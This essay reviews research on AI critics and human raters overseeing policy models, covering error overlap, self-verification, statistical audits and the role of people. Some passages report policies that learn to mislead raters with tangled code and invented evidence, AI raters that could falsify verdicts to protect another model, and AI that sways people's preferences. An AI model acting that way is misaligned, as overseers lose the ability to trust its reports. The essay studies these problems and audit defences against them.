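The researchers suspected that the critic lost because it had done much less work than the policy. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. A critic of about the same ability probably can't work out in one attempt why one solution is right and another is subtly wrong.

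The 2024 study didn't much explore the obvious remedy of giving the critic more attempts. Iyengar tested a version of it with AI raters instead of critics. Eight AI raters had each judged Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. Iyengar compared the verdict of one randomly chosen rater with the majority verdict of nine random draws from the eight.

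| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, nine verdicts instead of one | up from 50.7% to 53.4% | down by a quarter |
| Correct answers accepted, nine verdicts instead of one | up from 93.1% to 95.5% | up by 7% |
| Change in final accuracy when choosing among 64 answers | almost none | +4.8 points |

The difference comes from how many raters each wrong answer fools. If a wrong answer fools two of the eight, one random verdict accepts it 25% of the time and a majority of nine verdicts accepts it only about 5% of the time. If it fools six of the eight, those figures become 75% and 95%. Taking more verdicts makes the result more likely to match what most raters already think. Of the 11,015 wrong answers to the mathematics problems, a third fooled at least six of the eight raters.

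*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that AI raters improve when they use finer scores, evaluate an answer repeatedly and judge each criterion separately, and that this helps them choose the best of several attempts at long tasks. An AI rater that uses extra computing to judge criteria separately may notice something it would overlook in a general verdict, but as with routing, repetition doesn't fix a mistake that the AI makes every time.

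### How alike are models' mistakes?

Whether a critic shares the policy's blind spots is hard to measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing correction for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

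Two models agree on a question here if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. For two models that are each right half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so agreement of 82% gives a k of 0.64. The models in the first pair are about as similar to each other as those in the second, although the pairs' raw agreement differs by 12 points.

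CAPA, the researchers' own measure, refines this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy.

One study measured how similar models' mistakes were on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

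*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) deals with accuracy differently, by taking only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. Using a critic from another company may therefore help less as both companies' models improve.

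Some of the trend could come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake. The better the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. The questions also called for answers, not critiques, and a model that can't solve a problem may still notice a flaw in someone else's solution. Both studies are decent evidence that capable models share weaknesses, but they don't measure how many faults a critic would miss.

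Greater similarity also doesn't mean more shared mistakes in total. For two models with the same error rate e, k is the correlation between their errors, and the chance that the critic would also get a question wrong, given that the policy did, is e + k(1 − e). Some made-up numbers show how the two trends combine:

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 40% | 10% |
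| Similarity (k) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Questions both get wrong, per 1,000 | 232 | 64 |
| Share of the policy's errors that the critic would also make | 58% | 64% |

The stronger pair makes far fewer shared mistakes, but the critic is more likely to share any given mistake the policy makes. That likelihood increases only if similarity rises a lot. If k had risen only to 0.5, the share of the policy's mistakes that the critic would also make would have fallen from 58% to 55%.

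### Models that judge their own answers

Using one model as both policy and critic closes the gap in capability completely and makes the two as similar as they can be. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this and the alternatives with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. A model read a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and declared the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the benefit as

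gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

For example, take a policy that is right 60% of the time and an AI rater that accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the rater accepts 40% of the wrong answers, 77% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. AI raters accepted more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to those of the model they judged.

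This may be partly because strong models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% of solutions from two older model families. The wrong answers that remain have already passed one check by the same model, so a second check of the same kind finds little.

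AI raters also favour models that resemble them. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine AI raters in the study showed this preference, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the models under review.

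Changing the task can uncover some of the errors a model misses. McAleese and colleagues trained some models only to detect whether code contained a planted bug, then looked at the tenth of cases on which the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Critics from the same GPT-4 family still caught the bug in about 54% of those cases. A developer worried about shared blind spots can therefore try cheaper options before hiring a person, such as a different task or a critic from another family. A person's errors overlap less with an AI's than another model's do, but the person adds value only by catching faults that those cheaper checks miss.

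A critic that is well behind the policy may cause a different problem by objecting to correct answers that are beyond it. A human rater would then have more false criticisms to delete until the critic catches up. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that they shared with the marking model. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected every correct answer to a question the marking model had got wrong. A critic may do better than this crude method because it can examine the reasoning.

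### One hundred errors

Suppose a policy makes 100 errors and a human rater working alone catches 40 of them. One critic catches 60 and a better one catches 90. The number of errors that the human adds depends on the overlap:

| The human's 40 catches | Added to a critic that catches 60 | Added to a critic that catches 90 |
|---|---|---|
| All among the critic's | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the critic's | 16 | 4 |
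| Outside the critic's wherever possible | 40 | 10 |

In every row, the better critic leaves the human with the same number of extra catches or fewer. The general rule is

extra catches = errors the critic misses × share of those that the human catches

The critic's misses fall from 40 to 10, so the human's extra catches rise only if the share of misses the human catches more than quadruples. That share can't exceed 100%, so if the human already caught more than a quarter of the weaker critic's misses, the human must add less to a critic that catches 90.

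The number of errors that only the human catches can rise as the critic improves, if the human was adding very little before. Suppose the weaker critic misses 40 errors, most of them subtle, and the human catches 3 of these. The better critic finds the subtle errors and misses only 10, but those are of a kind that models overlook and people notice, so the human catches 7.

This can happen only if the new critic has lost some of the old one's abilities, as CriticGPT did with error types that were rare in its training, or if the policy has changed and these are 100 different errors. If the better critic caught everything the weaker one caught and 30 more of the same errors, it would miss only errors that the weaker critic also missed, and the human caught only 3 of those. Switching to a more capable policy and a critic made from the same model could cause both the lost abilities and the different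 errors.

Human checking becomes harder to justify as each extra catch takes more work. If the first policy is wrong on 20% of its answers, its 100 errors are spread over 500 answers, and a human who adds 16 catches makes one for every 31 answers. If the later policy is wrong on 5%, its 100 errors are spread over 2,000 answers, and a human who adds 4 catches makes one for every 500. CriticGPT's contractors typically spent fifty minutes on a critique. At that rate, an extra catch takes 26 hours of work with the first policy and 417 hours with the later one.

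However, one extra catch by the human rater removes a tenth of the errors that the better critic misses, compared with a fortieth of those that the weaker critic misses. Whether this justifies the cost depends on how the errors that nobody catches affect training.

### When the policy trains against its critic

If a critic's findings lower a policy's reward, training removes the faults that the critic catches and leaves or encourages those that it misses. Take the critic that catches 90 errors and a human who catches 40% of the rest. Suppose that training removes 80% of the faults that lower the reward:

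| | Critic catches | Only the human catches | Neither catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| After training against the critic | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| If the policy also learns 20 new faults that the critic misses | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| After further training against the human's extra catches | 18 | about 2 | 18 |

After the policy trains against the critic, the critic's catch rate falls from 90% to 64% of the remaining errors, or to 38% when the new faults are counted, even though the critic hasn't changed. The human adds more if people can see the new faults, then less once the policy trains on the human's verdicts. A developer who measured the human's value only at the end would find about two added catches and might conclude that human ratings weren't worth paying for, although those ratings had removed about ten faults.

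The table assumes that people can see the policy's new faults as easily as its old ones, but 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that they may not. Raters given three minutes accepted 41.0% of wrong answers to reading questions before training and 65.1% after, even though the reward model had learned from people who judged such answers without a time limit. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

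Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. One program passed every test its rater wrote but failed almost three-quarters of the full test suite. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

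A critic could have helped with some of this, for example by checking in seconds whether a quotation appeared in the text, which a person with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage might not manage. Wen and colleagues didn't test critics, but they did try to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead raters through ordinary training. A tool that catches planted faults can therefore miss faults that arise in ordinary training, which is a reason for caution about critics tested mainly on planted bugs.

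More recent work suggests that the problem can arise even when the reward doesn't depend on fallible human judgment. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. The trained models solved more problems and were better at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work. Because the researchers compared finished models, they couldn't tell which part of the training caused these changes.

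Adjusting the AI rater's pass mark can also remove some apparent evasion. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the large model than from the small one. When Iyengar set the pass mark separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still let through more from the large model, as expected by chance. The large model's answers generally scored higher, whether right or wrong. Developers should therefore recalibrate an AI rater for each new policy before concluding that the policy has found the rater's blind spots.

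Another response is to keep training the critic as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that alternates between improving a verifier, which looks for problems in mathematical proofs, and using it to train the model that writes the proofs. When new proofs become too hard for the verifier, the developers use more compute to check them and train the verifier on the resulting labels, without human annotation. A second check of the verifier's findings removes many hallucinated problems. The system did well on competition mathematics, which shows that training against a critic can produce a better policy. However, good results wouldn't reveal a type of flaw that the writer and the verifier both overlook, and labels from the same verifier could miss it too, even with more compute.

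Labels from a weaker but different source may add something that the stronger model lacks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the smaller model got right but a version of the larger model trained on the true answers got wrong. If human labels work the same way, people who catch a few errors that the critic misses could improve the policy on similar cases that no person rates. This is a guess, because all the labels in the experiment came from models.

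### Varying the gap with and without a human

To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to vary the gap between critic and policy and, at each gap, compare the critic alone with a human-critic team. Each of the main experiments did only part of this. Lu and colleagues varied both models across many pairs but had no human raters. McAleese and colleagues varied the critic's size but didn't add a contractor at each size, and their competition-code experiment compared people with and without critiques from a single critic. Wen and colleagues tested people on the policy's outputs from before and after its training but gave them no critic.

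A fairly cheap extension of the size experiment would have some contractors edit critiques of the same code from the small, medium and large critics, while others review the code with no critique. Repeating this with answers from weaker and stronger policies would separate the effect of a better critic from the effect of harder errors. Including a critic from another model family at each level would show whether humans catch faults that all models miss or only faults that one family misses.

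## Human labels as a check on the critic

A developer needs to know how often its critic is wrong, even if the critic outperforms every human rater. A few hundred human labels can provide an estimate that more verdicts from the same critic can't, even if the raters are no help in deciding any single case. The number of labels needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be and hardly at all on how many verdicts the critic gives, so the same audit could cover ten thousand verdicts or ten million.

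The audit labels do have to be right, though. Once the critic is more accurate than the raters, ordinary ratings no longer qualify.

### Correcting the critic's average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers are faulty. The critic judges 10,000 answers and calls 12% faulty. Without seeing the critic's verdicts, raters judge another 200 answers, chosen at random, and call 36 (18%) faulty. The critic also judges these 200 and calls 26 (13%) faulty, including 22 of the 36 that the raters called faulty.

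If the raters are right, the critic's figure for the audited answers was 5 points too low. Adding 5 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. This method is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, presented it as a way for scientists to use machine predictions without having to trust them:

corrected estimate = average AI label on the unaudited items − average of (AI label − human label) on the audited items

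The second term, called the rectifier, measures the AI's average bias. Subtracting it removes the bias, even when the cause is unknown.

The AI labels also make the estimate more precise than it would be with human labels alone. The critic flagged 13% of the audited answers and 12% of the others. This suggests that the audited sample happened to contain slightly more faults than usual, which the correction allows for.

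How far to trust such a hint depends on how good the critic is. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on unaudited items − AI average on audited items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. With plenty of AI labels, the best value is close to the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels. In this example it is 0.75.

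| Method | Estimated share of faulty answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's labels only | 12% | ±0.6 points |
| Human labels only | 18% | ±5.3 points |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 17% | ±4.1 points |
| PPI, λ = 0.75 | 17.2% | ±4.0 points |

The critic's labels give by far the smallest margin, but their estimate of 12% falls just outside the ranges from the other methods.

The weight matters more when the critic is poor. If the human and AI labels vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5, PPI without the weight is less precise than using the human labels alone. With the best weight, the AI labels can't make the estimate less precise, at least in large samples. In a small audit, the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels, and an inaccurate weight could add noise. *No Free Lunch* analyses the method without assuming a large sample.

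### How many human labels the critic saves

With plentiful AI labels and the best weight, the saving has a simple formula:

human labels needed = (1 − r²) × human labels needed without the AI

Here r is the correlation between the human and AI labels. Its square is the share of the variation in human labels that the AI labels account for, so the human labels only have to average out the rest. For an audit that would take 1,000 human labels without the AI:

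| Correlation (r) | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

These figures assume an unlimited supply of AI labels. At a correlation of 0.9, the number of human labels needed would rise from 190 to 206 with 10,000 AI labels, and to 436 with only 1,000.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. In the example, the critic and the raters agreed on 91% of the audited answers, mostly because both approved the many sound ones. The correlation was only 0.67, which made the 200 human labels worth about 357.

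The reduction in labels varies just as much in real research. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many labels researchers would need to establish a finding with and without machine predictions. With predictions, researchers needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In a study of income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 instead of 6,653, only 16% fewer. In every application, treating the predictions as the truth produced a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

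The basic method requires two things of an audit:

- The audited answers must come from the same population as the rest. Labels from confidence routing don't meet this condition, because people see only the cases the AI is unsure of.
- The AI's labels must not depend on the audit data. If a developer trains the critic on the audit labels, it will look better on those answers than on others, so the next audit needs new labels.

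Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases in which the population changes in a known way. For example, they used labelled images from 2013 to help count plankton in images from 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the images. But a new policy may make new kinds of mistakes, which an audit of the old policy can't reveal. It is safest to audit again after each substantial round of training.

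PPI also corrects an average without showing which of the critic's 10,000 verdicts are wrong. A developer can use it to measure a policy or decide whether a critic is good enough to use, but a reward model trained on the individual verdicts would still learn the critic's mistakes. PPI can correct some fitted models too, including logistic regression, which resembles the formula that links reward scores to preferences. But the main guarantees in *PPI++* are for problems much simpler than training a neural network.

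### A critic level with its policy saves at most half

Park, Zecchin and Simeone note in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* that researchers have already used prediction-powered inference (PPI) to correct AI raters. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many human labels this can save when the model under review is at least as good as the AI judging it.

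They compare how often the policy's answers are right with how often the judge's verdicts are right. Their main result assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy. It follows that r² is at most 0.5, so the AI can at best halve the number of human labels needed. They also prove that no other unbiased method beats weighted PPI with the same random samples of right-or-wrong labels.

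An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the critic also gives 100 wrong verdicts. Both are then right 90% of the time, but the critic's mistakes could take different forms:

| Faults caught | False alarms | r² | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 96% |

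Even in the best case, the critic raises one false alarm for every real fault, so an answer it flags has only an even chance of being faulty. As faults become rarer, r² in this best case rises towards 0.5 but never passes it. Having the critic give probabilities instead of verdicts can help, but Dorner and colleagues show that PPI still has the same limit.

The saving is much smaller if the critic makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose the critic judges the policy's answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. If the critic gets wrong every question the policy gets wrong, plus some others, it approves all of the policy's mistakes and can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 11%.

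Without human labels, such a critic would also rank policies backwards, because it marks down every correct answer that differs from its own. Real models don't overlap so perfectly, but when Dorner and colleagues graded the top ten models on MMLU against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, the ranking was still badly scrambled.

In the tests, savings were usually well short of the limit on MMLU and closer to it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot replies. When the judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, only strong judges marking the much weaker Llama 2 7B cut the labels needed by more than half. Checking subjects separately didn't help much. When GPT-4 marked two stronger models, it didn't beat the limit on any of MMLU's 57 subjects. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

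The limit depends on judging being about as hard as answering. A critic built from the same model as the policy could make fewer mistakes than the policy if faults are easier to spot than to avoid, or if its developers have trained it specifically to find them. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose error rate is ε times the policy's can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. If 5% of a critic's verdicts are wrong, the maximum reduction is a factor of 4 when the policy is wrong 10% of the time, but only a factor of 2 when the policy is wrong 5% of the time. The critic therefore becomes less useful in an audit as the policy improves, even if its own accuracy stays the same.

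The audit also needs more human labels as policies improve. Without AI help, a developer would need about 860 labels to measure a fault rate of 10% to within 2 points, and about 9,500 to measure a rate of 1% with the same relative precision, to within 0.2 points. A critic no better than the policy could reduce the 9,500 to 4,750 at best, which at fifty minutes a label is nearly 4,000 hours of work. That is a lot of work for a single measurement, but far less than having people check millions of training labels.

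### When the audit labels are wrong

PPI estimates what the raters would have said if they had judged every answer, which is useful only if they would have been right on average. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers are faulty. The critic catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound answers, so its estimate of the fault rate is 4.95%. The raters catch 70% of the faults but wrongly flag 10% of the sound answers, so their estimate is 13%. An audit by these raters would therefore move the critic's nearly correct estimate to about 13%, and collecting more ratings would make the developer more confident in that wrong figure.

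Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both the AI and the Prolific raters against labels from high-quality raters. If they had used the Prolific majority as the answer key, their 87.7%-accurate AI would have matched it only about 73% of the time, assuming human and AI errors were unrelated. Related errors would have raised the figure, but the AI would still have lost credit for correct answers that the majority got wrong.

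It is better to treat ordinary ratings as another set of cheap, biased labels and correct them with a smaller number of reliable ones. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to people too. If crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the policy, it can't reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half.

Experts are the obvious source of reliable labels, but they are expensive and don't always agree. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models' answers on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. As the original experts become unavailable, it also gets harder to test new models on the same terms. Using a model to fill in missing labels when experts are scarce makes the check circular. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality test cases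 and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so for most cases the reported accuracy measures agreement with another model.

Running a program against tests or planting a fault in an answer can establish that some errors exist without relying on anyone's opinion. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what AI judges miss, used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint pointed at the right passage. No person checked those decisions, so the paper advises readers to rely on its results from existing labels and automatic checkers instead. But tests can miss mistakes too, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

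Planted faults can also make ordinary raters more useful by revealing how often they are wrong. If a developer mixes them with answers known to be sound and finds that raters catch 70% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, the 13% in the example is easy to correct:

true rate = (13% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) = 5%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds an AI judge's hit and false-alarm rates into the estimate, and notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as true or use rough corrections. The estimate is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the developer believed that the raters' false-alarm rate was 11% instead of 10%, the estimated fault rate would fall from 5% to 3.4%.

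Another option is to have an expert investigate the cases where the critic and the rater disagree, with more time and access to both sides' reasons. The outside security firms do something similar when they try to reproduce a vulnerability an AI has reported. Investigating disagreements focuses the expert's time on cases where at least one side must be wrong, but it misses faults that both sides overlook. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the critic and the rater agree.

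Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think there may already be no good source of labels for some questions, such as those involving moral reasoning. If even experts can't tell whether the critic is right, an audit measures only how often the critic agrees with them.

### Could an AI predict what people want?

A less knowledgeable person might still have the final say on questions about human preferences. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about what they prefer. An AI may know more about medicine than a patient does, but the patient decides which side effects are acceptable. They also doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them, because values change.

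This argument supports the authority of the people whose preferences are at stake, but it supports the authority of paid raters less than it may seem to. A rater who guesses which reply a stranger preferred is predicting, just as an AI is. When Shi and colleagues gave raters that task, the raters did no better than chance.

In a comment on a post by Bridgers and colleagues, a reader named Charlie raised the more basic objection that AI will eventually be able to predict how people behave in new situations. Bridgers replied that a value counts as a human value only if people hold it, so people must confirm that the AI has understood them. Charlie accepted that people are the source of information about human values, but not that they have to review the AI's decisions. Charlie argued that if an AI can accurately predict what a committee would say about a proposal, it can use the prediction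 without the committee having to meet.

Audit statistics suggest a compromise. If an AI's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the committee's decisions, a developer could measure the committee's average view just as precisely with 2% as many meetings. Some meetings would still be needed to establish that the correlation was 0.99. The correlation would also come from questions the committee had already considered. Past meetings are not a sample of the same population as a completely new situation, so the statistics give the least assurance in new situations, where Jain and colleagues' argument is strongest.

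Charlie also objected that people are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, because they give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. Bridgers suggested using experts from different cultures, giving them time to deliberate, and having AI help them spot biases and contradictions. For example, people could answer a series of questions, an AI could turn their answers into a draft constitution (written rules for another AI to follow), and the people could then criticise the draft. The AI could also challenge criticisms that seemed inconsistent with what people had said before.

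That last step could help people think more clearly, but it also gives the AI a chance to talk them out of a reasonable objection. Charlie argued that giving real people control exposes the process to more manipulation than using a prediction made inside the AI. The models that Wen and colleagues trained did learn to convince raters of wrong answers. If an AI has already changed people's preferences, it will pass an audit that checks whether it satisfies them. Recording what people want before they hear the AI's case would at least reveal the change, though not whether they changed their minds for good reasons.

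### Are people easier to trust?

Jain and colleagues also argue that people could make the rating process harder to exploit. A policy that has learned to exploit a critic's weaknesses may not fool a person with different ones. But training can teach a policy to exploit people too, and a second critic from another developer might give some of the same protection for less money.

Their final argument is that a sufficiently capable AI rater might hide its aims and deliberately give false ratings, for example to protect another model. People can lie and sabotage too, but Jain and colleagues point out that institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against bad actors. This argument is weaker for paid online raters, whom a developer may never meet and who might copy their answers from a chatbot. Even an honest human rater can't protect against sabotage that is too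 subtle for them to recognise.

An audit can make sabotage harder if the critic can't tell which verdicts people will check. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect all the critic's verdicts before choosing the audit sample at random. This works much better against frequent sabotage than against rare sabotage. If a critic falsified one verdict in 1,000, an audit of 500 would have about a 61% chance of missing every false one. Raters would have to check about 3,000 verdicts for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it as false.
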